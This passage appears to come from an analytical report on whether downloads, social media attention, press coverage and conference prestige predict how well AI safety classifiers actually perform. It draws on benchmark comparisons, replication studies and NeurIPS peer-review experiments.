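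The ranking of classifiers can also change within a single benchmark. In GuardBench, the first version of MD-Judge ranks second of 15 on English responses but 11th on the overall average, because it does much worse on German, French, Italian and Spanish prompts. In Kang and colleagues' test, Llama Guard 4's F1 ranges from 5.3 on violations of the EU's AI Act to 83.5 on cybersecurity. The software company Red Hat ran Llama Guard 4 on GuardBench datasets and measured recall of 71% to 93% on three of them, far above the 33% that Harsh and colleagues found overall.

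A newer version of a well-known safety classifier can perform much worse than an older one. In Kang and colleagues' test, Llama Guard 2 scored 64.4 on the EU's privacy law, while Llama Guard 4 scored 6.0. The older model's reputation would therefore have been a poor reason to choose the newer one for that purpose.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that ten guard models all did worse on new prompts than on public ones.

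### How prevalence can change the order

Artificial Analysis tested guards on 7,232 prompts from three public datasets. One is ToxicChat, where only about 7% of the prompts are toxic. Another is XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones. The company gives the three datasets equal weight when it averages a guard's F1 scores, so each of the 450 XSTest prompts counts about 11 times as much as each of the 5,083 from ToxicChat.

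The low prevalence in ToxicChat could reorder the guards even if their error rates stayed the same. Suppose Qwen Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard kept the recall and false positive rates that Harsh and colleagues measured:

| Guard and setting | F1 with 54.7% unsafe | F1 with 7% unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard, "controversial" counts as unsafe | 76% | 21% |
| Qwen Guard, "controversial" counts as safe | 61% | 39% |
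| gpt-oss-safeguard | 38% | 23% |

If 7% of the test items were unsafe, gpt-oss-safeguard would score slightly higher than the version of Qwen Guard that came first in the 14-model test. The better setting for Qwen Guard would also change. Harsh and colleagues justify counting "controversial" as unsafe partly by the gain in F1, but that gain depends on a test set where more than half the items are unsafe.

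These figures show only the effect of prevalence and are not predictions for ToxicChat. Actual scores would probably be higher, because ToxicChat's safe prompts are real questions to a chatbot, and few are as borderline as the safe items in the 14-model test.

Artificial Analysis concludes that no guard is best for every product, because some catch more harm and others leave more harmless text alone. It ran the test in partnership with NVIDIA, whose own guards were among those tested, but says it did the analysis independently. Its choice of data could also favour particular guards, for example because one of the three datasets comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which made WildGuard.

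### Why disagreement between tests weakens every correlation

Suppose a signal such as downloads reflects how good a guard really is. Each test also reflects that quality, but mixes it with effects of its own, such as its label source, its language or its share of harmful items. Downloads that reflect only quality can't predict those effects, so they will correlate less strongly with the test than with quality itself. The standard formula for this weakening, called attenuation, is:

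observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the signal)

Reliability is the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between guards. Researchers can estimate it from the correlation between two comparable tests.

The 14-model test's reliability can be roughly estimated by ranking its guards by recall, once on the automatically labelled items and once on the human-labelled ones. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.65. If that is the test's reliability, a signal that ranked the guards perfectly by true quality would have an expected correlation of only √0.65, or about 0.81, with the test results. A signal with a true correlation of 0.5 would have an observed correlation of about 0.40. If that signal were download counts, and restarting servers and similar noise made them as unreliable as the test, the observed correlation would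 be about 0.33.

The 0.65 is based on only 14 guards, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. The 0.65 may also be too high for this purpose, because a guard that flags almost everything has high recall on both sets of items whether or not it is good.

A signal can beat the limit if it shares a test's peculiarities. For instance, if developers downloaded guards mainly to block insults, downloads might closely match a ranking based on Perspective's labels but would then poorly match one based on a test about privacy law. No signal can closely match several tests whose rankings differ greatly.

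The formula also assumes that the tests are imperfect measures of one underlying quality. But they disagree partly because adopters have different needs. A guard that ignores swearing is worse for a children's forum and may be better for a novelist's writing assistant. More data would reduce random error in the scores, but it wouldn't remove this source of disagreement.

A weak correlation between downloads and scores on one test could mean that downloads are a poor guide to quality, that the test is a poor guide, or that the test measures something the adopters didn't need.

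### The missing comparison with downloads

No published study appears to have compared safety classifiers' download rankings with their recall. Harsh and colleagues compared recall with model size but not with popularity. No public set of download counts from the time of the test covers even ten of the 14 guards. Hugging Face's model pages show downloads for only the last 30 days, so a count from late 2026 could reflect publicity that came after the test or because of it.

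If someone had recorded the counts for ten guards, the rank correlation between those counts and recall would have to exceed about 0.65 to be distinguishable from chance. The result would also depend on how one label is treated. Treating it differently moves Qwen Guard from first to 10th of 14 guards, and the resulting ranking has a correlation of only 0.80 with the original, although every guard's answers are the same.

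Harsh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.21 between model size and recall and concluded that larger guards are not safer. But 14 guards are too few to establish this, because the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about -0.36 to 0.67. Recall could rise fairly strongly with size, or fall. A similar correlation for downloads would be just as uncertain.

Unreliable tests make the necessary sample even larger. If the true correlation between downloads and quality were 0.27, a study would need about 105 guards to have an 80% chance of detecting it with a perfectly reliable test, and about 160 with a test whose reliability was 0.65.

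## Do social media attention and press coverage track the quality of research?

A developer may hear about a new guard from a social media post or a news story before seeing its page on a hub. Research on whether such attention goes to better work mostly covers papers in medicine, psychology, economics and ecology, and hardly any of it covers safety tools. Quality is easier to study in papers than in guards, however, because experts have rated the quality of tens of thousands of papers and other teams have repeated hundreds of the experiments they describe.

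### How an attention score is built

Altmetrics are counts of online attention to research, such as posts, news stories and saves in Mendeley, a program for storing references. The company Altmetric combines many of these counts into an Attention Score for each paper. It includes a mention if the mention links to the paper or if its text-mining software recognises the paper in a news story or policy document.

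Altmetric's score for a paper gives each kind of mention a weight. The University of Adelaide's *Attention Score* lists 8 points for a news story, 5 for a blog post and 1 for a tweet. An archived explanation from Altmetric lists 3 points for each organisation that cites the paper in a policy document, and counts a repost as 0.85 of a tweet. Altmetric also adjusts for who is posting, so a doctor sharing a paper with other doctors adds more to the paper's score than a journal's automated account does.

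Before those adjustments, a paper with two news stories, one blog post, 20 tweets and 10 reposts would score 16 + 5 + 20 + 8.5 = 49.5. A paper with 50 tweets and no news or blog coverage would score about the same. The score alone doesn't show where the attention came from, or whether the people posting admired the paper or were complaining about it. Altmetric warns that it "measures attention, not quality".

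Outsiders can't always reproduce the scores. The Scholarly Kitchen (2021), a blog about academic publishing, found that the score of a *Nature* paper on the coronavirus didn't match the published weights, and complained that the company had changed its method without announcing it.

### Attention and expert ratings

Early studies mostly compared altmetrics with citations. *Alternative metrics in scientometrics* (Bornmann, 2015) pooled their results and found an average correlation with citations of 0.003 for tweets, 0.12 for blog posts and 0.51 for saves in Mendeley. *Which papers cited which tweets?* (2020) dismisses tweets as mostly noise because few papers cite them, but a tweet that no paper cites could still point to a good paper.

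Citations are a form of attention, so expert ratings are a better test. *Do altmetric scores reflect article quality?* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2023) compared altmetrics for 67,030 articles in 34 fields with confidential grades from the Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment of research at British universities. Two experts had agreed a grade from one to four stars for each article, based on its originality, significance and rigour.

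Tweets had a rank correlation with quality above 0.3 in eight of the 34 fields. News stories also passed 0.3 in eight fields, though their correlations were generally weaker, and blog posts passed it in five. Saves in Mendeley had the strongest correlations, above 0.5 in three fields, but citation counts correlated with quality more strongly than Mendeley saves in all but two fields. Correlations were strongest in the health and physical sciences and weakest in the arts and humanities.

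A correlation of 0.3 is about as strong as the one between downloads and performance for sentiment models. By the same formula, and ignoring ties, the more tweeted of two papers would be better about 60% of the time. In most fields the figure would be lower.

The true relationship could be somewhat stronger or weaker. Universities choose which articles to submit, so the data include few poor papers, which probably lowers the correlations. The experts could also have known which papers were famous, which would raise the correlations. The team left out the 23.6% of articles that had no match in Altmetric's records. Many of these were in computer science, where Altmetric sometimes records attention under the preprint (the version posted online before publication) instead of the final article. The results are therefore least complete for the field closest to safety classifiers.

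### Promoting papers at random

Papers with many tweets often later get many citations, as *Twitter Predicts Citation Rates of Ecological Research* found for 1,599 papers in 20 journals. The tweets may bring in readers who later cite the paper, or an exciting result may attract both tweets and citations. A randomised trial can separate these explanations by promoting papers chosen at random.

Branch, Côté and colleagues (2024) ran such a trial using their own Twitter accounts, reported in *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion*. The 11 life scientists, who had an average of 15,257 followers at the start, each took on one journal. Every month the coordinator picked five new papers at random from each journal. The scientist tweeted about one in their usual style and did not tweet about the other four. After ten months they had 110 tweeted papers and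 440 controls, which they tracked for three years.

The tweets drew attention to the papers. In the five journals that supplied download data, tweeted papers had 3.9 times as many downloads as the controls on the day of the tweet and 2.6 times as many the day after. Three years later, the tweeted papers had an average Attention Score of 23.0, compared with 12.7 for the controls. They averaged 13.4 citations on Google Scholar, 12% more than the controls' 12.0, and had 7% more citations on Web of Science, but neither difference was statistically significant.

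Branch and colleagues conclude that the scientific literature seems resistant to gaming on social media. Their data don't support a conclusion that strong, because the trial was too small to detect a gain of this size. They estimate that a true gain of 12% would have needed about 330 tweeted papers to reach significance, and a gain of 7% about 770. Those numbers would give only about a 50% chance of detecting the gain, and an 80% chance would take more than twice as many papers.

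Branch and colleagues review four earlier trials, which had conflicting results. Two other trials, *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing* and *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles* (known as #TweetTheJournal), tested simple posts by journals.

| Trial | Papers | Promotion | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International Journal of Public Health* | 130, half promoted | The journal's blog, Facebook and Twitter | 4.11 v 3.65 after two years, not significant |
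| European cardiology journals | 694, half promoted | Twitter, with 24 hours of free access | 12% more |
| Chest surgery journals | Four tweeted a day | Tweets from 13 accounts | Rose by 3.1 v 0.7 in one year |
| *Cephalalgia*, a headache journal | 24 promoted, 24 not | Press releases, graphics, blogs and social media | 11% to 19% more after two years, depending on the database |
| Neurosurgery | 89 promoted, 88 not | One post | 5.35 v 7.09 after two years, not significant |
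| #TweetTheJournal | 80 promoted, 82 not | Twitter | Median of 1 in both groups after one year |
| Branch and colleagues | 110 promoted, 440 not | One tweet by a scientist | 7% to 12% more after three years, not significant |

The two most favourable Twitter trials are also the most disputed. In the cardiology trial, free access may have produced some of the extra citations. The analysis also assumed that citation counts vary less than they do, and correcting this makes the result non-significant. An outside reanalysis of the chest surgery trial found no benefit, though the trial team stands by its result.

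Most of the table is consistent with either a real gain of around 10% or no gain. The effect on attention is much clearer. Promotion raised the average Attention Score from 8.1 to 55.6 in the headache trial and the median from 1 to 4 in #TweetTheJournal, although the promoted papers were no better than the rest. A publisher can therefore multiply a paper's score with a modest campaign, and a company launching a classifier has the staff and the motive to do the same.

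### AI papers shared by two prominent accounts

Twitter may matter more in AI, where researchers use it heavily and conferences accept thousands of papers. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, studied AK (@_akhaliq) and Aran Komatsuzaki, who regularly share other people's new AI papers with their large Twitter followings. Between December 2018 and October 2023, AK shared 9,171 papers and Komatsuzaki 1,273.

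Rather than run a randomised trial, the team paired shared papers each with one that neither account had shared. Both papers had to come from the same year and the same conference or journal, and fall into the same bands for number of authors and for the authors' prominence. From the candidates, the team chose the paper closest in topic, using a language model to compare titles and abstracts. They found a match for about three-quarters of the shared papers.

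Papers shared by AK had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for the papers they were paired with. For Komatsuzaki, the medians were 31 and 12. The ratios are 1.7 and 2.6, so the "2-3 times" in the paper's abstract overstates the difference for AK.

To check whether the shared papers were better, the team looked up conference reviewers' scores. Both papers had scores in only 939 of the 7,222 pairs (13%), and in those pairs the shared papers did not score significantly higher. This may be the more useful result for a developer, since it suggests that a prominent account's choice is little help in telling which of two papers from the same conference is better. The accounts may still favour better conferences, which this comparison can't rule out because the papers were matched by conference.

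The team also used the review scores to estimate how much of the citation gap the sharing had caused. Before this correction, shared papers were 19 percentage points more likely than their partners to be in the top half for citations. The team subtracted the corresponding gap in review scores:

effect = (gap in the share with high citations) − (gap in the share with high review scores)

The team reasoned that a tweet can't affect review scores, so any gap in the scores must come from the papers themselves. The remaining effect was smaller but still statistically significant at every cut-off they tried.

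This correction works only if whatever makes people cite a paper impresses reviewers to the same degree, which seems doubtful. A paper that comes with a useful model or dataset can collect many citations despite mediocre reviews, and AK and Komatsuzaki may be good at spotting such papers. A tweet might also affect the reviews, because half of the papers were tweeted within 24 hours of appearing online, often before reviewers had finished.

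The matching is also loose in places. One of the team's own examples of a good match pairs a paper on how language models memorise their training data with one on how much data augmentation is worth. Papers about language models gained readers very quickly in these years, so part of the gap in that pair could come from the topic. The matching also doesn't account for where the authors work, except as far as their citation records reflect it.

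The citation gap in this study is many times larger than the 7% to 12% that Branch and colleagues measured. AK and Komatsuzaki may have much more influence over their field than 11 biologists have over theirs, but some of the gap is probably because they choose papers that would have been cited more anyway. They could test this by choosing more papers than they plan to share and flipping a coin to decide whether to share each one. Just under 400 papers in each group, as in the choice experiment proposed for safety classifiers, would be enough to detect an increase of ten percentage points in the proportion of papers with above-average citations. AK shares about 155 papers a month on average, so the sharing would take less than three months, and the citations would take another year or two to accumulate.

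### Do findings that fail get more citations?

Repeating an experiment is a harder test of research than expert ratings and review scores, which are opinions. It is also the closest equivalent in research to running a classifier on new data. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, collected citation counts for 80 papers that three large projects had tried to replicate: 41 from psychology journals, 18 from economics journals and 21 from *Nature* and *Science*. A paper counted as replicated if the new study found a statistically significant effect in the same direction, and half of the papers did not meet this standard.

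By the end of 2019, papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more a year. For comparison, a typical paper in *Nature* was getting about 44 citations a year, and one in a top psychology journal between three and six. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that editors and reviewers relax their standards when a result is interesting, but acknowledge that they could not test this.

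The finding is less solid than the paper's title suggests. The gap was largest for *Nature* and *Science*, which published only eight of the papers that failed to replicate, so a few famous papers could account for much of the gap. In psychology alone, the gap was small and not statistically significant. The link also weakened, and narrowly missed significance, when replication was measured by the size of the repeated effect relative to the original instead of as pass or fail.

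In the 2024 blog post *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, which shares the paper's title, Carol Ting objects to the label "nonreplicable", and the statistician Andrew Gelman agrees. A single failed replication doesn't prove a finding false, and a second attempt might succeed. The label also depends heavily on how success is defined. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) applied 13 definitions to one set of replications, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%.

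A reader of the same blog suspected that replicators choose famous papers they expect to fail. This is less of a problem because the three projects took their experiments from specified journals and years.

Other studies mostly find no relationship between citations and replication. *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?* (Coupé and Reed, 2022) mentions two analyses of the psychology project that found no difference in citations between studies that replicated and studies that didn't. *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators* (Dougherty and Horne, 2022) tested whether citations predicted replication success in 190 attempts, and errors in reported statistics and strength of evidence in 45,144 articles. Citations predicted all three weakly and inconsistently, and more-cited papers sometimes did worse.

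Computational biology is an exception. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* found that models whose results others could reproduce had on average 3.4 more citations than the rest in 2013–2020, or about 30% more. Someone who builds on a broken model may discover the fault at once, whereas people who cite a psychology experiment seldom repeat it. Safety classifiers are software, like the biological models, but what they fail to detect is as easy to overlook as a false finding in psychology.

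Researchers also keep citing papers after they fail to replicate. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that only 12% of later citations to the failed papers acknowledged the failure. Coupé and Reed compared 204 replicated economics papers with others that had similar citation histories, and found no loss of citations after a negative replication. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023), a study of 228 papers, found that a failed replication predicted a decline of about 14%. If developers respond to a bad test result as researchers do to a failed replication, a guard that tests badly will keep most of its users.

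### News coverage

News stories seem no better than citations at picking out findings that hold. *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers* compared 156 studies that newspapers had covered with later meta-analyses, which pool all the studies on a question. The meta-analyses agreed with 48.7% of the studies overall, 34.0% of those that were the first on their question, and 56.3% of later ones. The lower figure for first studies is a reason for extra caution about any first report, including the launch of any classifier. These figures don't show that journalists choose worse studies than the ones they ignore.

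Wu, Yang and Uzzi (2023), in *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers*, found that psychology papers with more media attention were more likely to fail to replicate. However, nobody had tried to replicate most of the roughly 14,000 papers in the study, so the team estimated each paper's chances with a machine-learning model trained on the text of 388 papers that others had tried to replicate. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023), in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, found duplicates in the training data and showed that the predictions also vary with writing style. If journalists prefer papers written in a certain style, and the model gives that style lower scores, the link with media attention could appear even if coverage had nothing to do with replication.

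Predictions of whether a finding will replicate are weak. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* found that human and machine forecasts had a median correlation of only 0.23 with replication outcomes. The claim that the media favour findings that fail to replicate is therefore plausible but unproven.

### Where exaggeration starts

Much science news begins as a press release. Sumner and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 releases from 20 leading British universities with the underlying papers and 668 news stories. They counted a claim as exaggerated if it went further than the paper.

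| Kind of exaggeration | Releases that contained it | News stories with it, if the release had it | News stories with it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal results applied to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Journalists added some exaggeration of their own, but news stories contained far more when the press release was already exaggerated. Exaggerated press releases did not clearly get more coverage.

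Sumner and colleagues only observed existing releases, so they couldn't rule out that some topics invite exaggeration from both press officers and journalists. Adams and colleagues (2019) addressed this in *Claims of causality in health news*, a randomised trial of 312 releases from nine press offices. For some releases, they proposed headlines and main claims that matched the strength of the evidence. Press offices didn't always accept the changes, so the comparison by random assignment shows only a small improvement, with 56% of news headlines matching the evidence compared with 52%. When releases are grouped by the wording they actually used, the figures are 60% for wording that matched the evidence and 32% for wording that didn't, but this comparison is no longer randomised. Accurate wording didn't reduce coverage, since 55% of releases in each group made the news.

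*A New Replication Crisis*, UC San Diego's press release about Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's own study, has the same fault. Its opening sentence, which Gelman quotes, says that papers that fail to replicate are cited more "because their findings are interesting", which the paper offers only as a possible explanation. The release also says that papers that replicate "are cited 153 times less" than those that fail. This sounds like a ratio but is a difference of 153 citations, and the wording comes from the paper itself.

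For someone choosing a tool, ten news stories about a launch may amount to one source, because all ten journalists may have repeated the claims in the company's announcement without checking them.

### IBM's launch text for Granite Guardian

AI companies usually write these announcements themselves. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* is a fairly restrained example. IBM published it when its Granite Guardian models took six of the top ten places on GuardBench, the leaderboard discussed in the previous section. Researchers at the European Commission built the benchmark, so IBM had good reason to present the result as outside evidence.

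In the same paragraph as the ranking, IBM reports that the top three models "have also been embraced publicly, with nearly 36,000 downloads on Hugging Face". IBM doesn't claim that downloads prove quality, but a reader could easily take the ranking and the downloads as independent evidence that the models are good. The downloads add almost no evidence, because IBM doesn't say what period they cover and a few customers' servers could account for most of them.

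The GuardBench result deserves more weight, but IBM should have reported it in more detail. The company gives scores of 85% and 86% for its four best models and 76% to 82% for NVIDIA's and Meta's, but it doesn't explain what the percentages measure or report recall or false positive rates. An IBM researcher says the models did well on benchmarks the team "hadn't tested them on". That leaves open whether the models had trained on similar data, and only five of GuardBench's 40 datasets were new.

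IBM also quotes a LinkedIn post in which one of its own senior researchers says that no other single guard covers so many risks. A journalist in a hurry could use this text to write a story with a ranking, a download count and an expert's praise, all supplied by IBM.

### Extending the evidence to safety tools

None of these studies measured attention to a safety classifier and then tested the classifier. The link between attention and quality could be weaker for classifiers than for papers, because launch announcements are not peer reviewed and most readers cannot check their claims. It could also be stronger, if the people who post about classifiers have tried them.

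To find out, researchers would need to record the posts, news stories and stars each new classifier receives in its first month, before outside results can influence them. They would then compare that attention with the classifier's recall on unpublished data, at a fixed false positive rate. There are probably too few guard models for a reliable answer, so they could calculate the correlation separately for guard models, image filters and detectors of personal data, then pool the three figures.

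An experiment on launch announcements would be quicker. A company that releases several classifiers a year could write two versions of each announcement, one with the download count and one with the false positive rate instead, and send each to a random half of its press contacts. The resulting stories would show whether reporters mention an error rate when they are given one, and whether including it reduces coverage.

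## Does publication at a prestigious venue predict that results will hold?

Companies can publish launch announcements without any outside check. A paper at a leading conference has at least been read by several experts, so a developer may trust the classifier it describes. The most prestigious machine learning venues are mostly conferences rather than journals. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the best known, and each accepts roughly a quarter to a third of the papers it reviews.

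### What conference reviewers check

At NeurIPS 2021, reviewers assessed each paper's originality, quality, clarity and significance and gave it a score from 1 to 10. They also rated their own confidence on the review form, which Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) reproduce in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. Only the highest of the five confidence levels meant that a reviewer had carefully checked the mathematics and other details, so reviewers who had not could still call themselves "fairly confident". On this form, reviewers were not asked to run the code or try the method on new data.

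Some newer rules are stricter. The NeurIPS (2026) guidelines for papers on evaluations and datasets require authors to submit their code if their main contribution is a reusable tool, and instruct reviewers to verify that it runs. This can catch a broken tool, but reviewers don't have to repeat the experiments or read the supplementary material. They also have little time. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) assumes three hours per review, and labelling a new test set for a safety classifier would take much longer.

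Reviewers can also miss errors that are visible in the paper. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng et al., 2026) cites an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw the experimenters had inserted.

### Two committees judge the same papers

NeurIPS has twice measured how much acceptance depends on who reviews a paper. In 2014, the programme chairs randomly chose about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions and had two separate committees review each one, as Cortes and Lawrence (2021) describe in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 without telling the committees which papers had a second set of reviewers.

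| | NeurIPS 2014 | NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the experiment | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Neither accepted, or authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Accepted papers that the other committee did not accept | 49.4% | 50.6% |

Different reviewers would therefore have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Acceptance still helps predict what other experts would think. If the 2021 committees had chosen at random, about 77% of the papers accepted by one would have been rejected by the other. A paper that one committee accepted had a 49% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 15% for a paper that the first had rejected.

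The committees agreed even less on the conference's higher honours. In 2021, one committee picked 29 papers for talks or "spotlights" and the other picked 25, but only three were on both lists.

When the organisers asked the senior committee members responsible about the split decisions, 48% of the answers described a borderline paper with no real disagreement. In other cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed. The organisers eventually rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because of what they considered a fatal flaw. The experiment may somewhat overstate the disagreement, since some authors replied in detail only to the more favourable set of reviews.

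The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.59 after discussion. If that is the scores' reliability, their expected correlation with a perfect measure of quality is at most about 0.77, by the attenuation formula from the section on outside tests. Their correlation with whether results hold could be much lower, because reviewers also reward novelty and importance.

### Review scores and later citations

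Committees can agree on which papers to accept and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references.

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence compared its review scores with the papers' citations, using the logarithm of the citation counts so that a few famous papers would not dominate. The correlation was 0.05 for the 414 accepted papers, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.22 for the 680 rejected papers they could find. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones.

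The evidence for this is limited. Most accepted papers had high scores, and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. Almost half of the rejected papers are missing from the comparison. Citations also measure attention, which is a poor guide to whether findings replicate, according to the previous section. The result is a reason not to use high scores to predict influence, but it can't show whether findings in high-scoring papers were more likely to be true.

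### Larger conferences and AI-assisted review

Conferences have grown much larger since these experiments. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used public scores from ICLR to simulate pairs of committees for each year from 2017 to 2025. The simulated committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers, with no clear trend over time. Huang also tested the method against the NeurIPS 2021 experiment. It predicted 21.9% disagreement, but the real committees had disagreed on 26.6% of the papers that reached a decision, so the method probably underestimates disagreement.

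Arbuzov and colleagues used reviewers' first scores, given before any discussion, to estimate how much reviewers agree. The correlation between two reviews of the same paper fell from an estimated 0.27 at ICLR 2023 to 0.19 at ICLR 2027, whose reviews are already public. Over the same period, the number of reviewed papers rose from 4,833 to 40,458. In their simulations, the share of accepted papers that belonged in the top 32% by quality fell from 67.5% to 58.5%. "Quality" here means whatever the reviewers' scores for a paper have in common, so a flaw that reviewers generally overlook would not count against it.

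The two studies are compatible because Huang used final scores, and Arbuzov and colleagues also found no trend in final scores up to 2025. Discussion makes a paper's reviewers agree more with one another, but doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. At NeurIPS 2021, the correlation between the two committees' average scores rose only from 0.575 before discussion to 0.586 after it.

Organisers have started to test whether AI can help with peer review. At ICML 2026, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to one of two policies. One banned language models, and the other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own text. The choice of policy made almost no difference to scores or decisions, with acceptance rates of 27.0% and 26.5%. However, 22.5% of surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model anyway, so the trial probably understates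 the effect of using one. The trial also did not test letting AI judge papers, which both policies prohibited.

Other experiments measured different outcomes. Kim and colleagues describe a trial with over 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, in which 27% of the reviewers who received automated feedback revised their reviews. The revised reviews were longer, and blinded judges found them more informative. In *APRES* (2026), committees of language models disagreed less than the NeurIPS committees had, but models can agree because they miss the same problems. NeurIPS (2026) planned another trial to compare unassisted reviews with reviews that used either of two kinds of AI assistance, and to have senior committee members assess the results.

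None of these outcomes shows whether reviewers catch more false results. Organisers could measure this by inserting known errors into volunteers' papers and counting how many errors reviewers find with and without AI.

### Do prestigious journals publish more reliable work?

Researchers have studied the relationship between prestige and reliability more closely in journals than in conferences. Brembs (2018), in *Prestigious Science Journals Struggle to Reach Even Average Reliability*, reviewed studies that compared journals' ranks with the methodological quality of the articles they published. Rank here mostly means impact factor, which is based on how often other papers cite a journal's articles.

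| What the studies measured | Result for higher-ranking journals |
|---|---|
| Duplicated images in biomedical papers | Fewer |
| Criteria for evidence-based medicine | More met in two studies, no clear difference in two |
| Statistical power in neuroscience (the chance of detecting a real effect) | No clear difference |
| Statistical power in cognitive neuroscience and psychology | Lower |
| Blinded assessment in animal experiments | No clear difference |
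| Random assignment in animal experiments | Reported less often |
| Computer models of molecules | Below average in five leading journals |
| Links between genes and psychiatric traits | More exaggerated, from smaller samples |
| Errors in gene names and *p*-values | More |

Brembs's most cautious conclusion is that reliability doesn't depend on a journal's rank. The table supports this better than the stronger claim that prestigious journals are worse. Most of the measures concern methods, and a study with weak methods can still reach a correct result. Some differences also have explanations other than poor research. For example, leading journals may have more gene-name errors because they publish longer gene lists. Brembs is a strong critic of journal rankings and didn't combine the studies into one estimate. He later published a *Corrigendum* for several errors in the article, including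 one that confused rejection rates with acceptance rates.

The exaggerated gene studies suggest how a venue can make published results less reliable without anyone cheating. Suppose many teams each find a change that raises a classifier's recall by 2 percentage points, and they measure the gain with a standard error of 3 points. That error is typical if recall is near 80% and each version of the classifier is tested on a separate set of about 350 harmful items. If a conference accepts only gains of at least 5 points, it will accept about 16% of the teams, and their reported gains will average 6.6 points. Other researchers who retest the accepted classifiers will measure an average gain of 2 points. With test sets nine times as large, only about one team in 740 would reach 5 points by luck.

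*Deep impact* describes a similar pattern in science, in which a high-ranking journal publishes a striking first result and lower-ranking journals then publish weaker or failed replications.

### What replication projects found

Large replication projects test this more directly. The largest described in the previous section, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tried to replicate findings from 164 papers in 54 well-known journals. Of those papers, 49.3% replicated by the usual test of statistical significance. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Publication in a well-known journal therefore didn't guarantee that a result would hold, but the project's overall rate can't show whether results from lesser-known journals would have replicated less often.

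Earlier projects had similar results. According to The New York Times (2026), 39% of 100 psychology papers replicated, as did fewer than half of 50 experiments in cancer biology.

Dougherty and Horne examined journals' impact factors as well as citations. *Papers in high-impact journals ‘have more statistical errors’*, a Times Higher Education article that seems to describe an earlier version of their analysis, reports that papers in journals with higher impact factors tended to have weaker statistical evidence and were less likely to replicate.

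But among the 80 papers that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy studied, those from *Nature* and *Science* replicated more often. Of these 21 papers, 13 replicated (62%), compared with about 27 of the 59 from psychology and economics journals (46%). The difference could easily be due to chance, and it may reflect differences in subject matter or in how each project ran its replications. The other journals were also prestigious within their fields.

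Details inside a paper can predict replication better than the journal's name, but still only weakly. Across psychology's replication projects, *Challenging the N-Heuristic* found a rank correlation of 0.21 between effect size and replication success. Sample size had no relationship with success, perhaps because researchers use larger samples when they expect small effects.

None of these projects covered machine learning. Leading venues in that field have published defences against attacks on AI systems, but these defences often proved much weaker when other researchers retested them.

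### Filtering, scrutiny and shared code

The NeurIPS experiments suggest that prestigious venues filter out weak work, since a second committee was much less likely to accept a paper the first had rejected than one it had accepted. But authors can submit a rejected paper elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence found that 427 of the papers NeurIPS rejected in 2014 appeared at other venues, including 72 at AAAI and 33 at ICML, both major AI conferences. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that a paper right at ICLR's quality cutoff has a 40% chance of acceptance. If that chance were the same at every conference, the paper would have a 78% chance of getting into at least one of three. A developer who trusts any paper from a leading conference is therefore relying on a weaker filter than any single conference applies.

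Filtering by venue can also exclude useful work. A developer who read only papers from main conference programmes would miss the comparison of 14 guards by Harsh and colleagues, which was a workshop paper.

Prestige may also draw scrutiny, because more readers have more chances to find an error. This could explain why high-ranking journals retract more papers. Brembs doubts that it explains much, because extra readers should increase both retractions and citations, yet journal rank accounts for nearly 80% of the variation in retractions and only about 20% of the variation in citations. This argument is weak, since people cite a paper for different reasons than they investigate one, and journals retract only about 0.05% of papers. Scrutiny may well find more errors in prestigious venues, but developers benefit only if they hear about those errors. NeurIPS helps by publishing the reviews of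 accepted papers, which can alert a developer to a weak test set.

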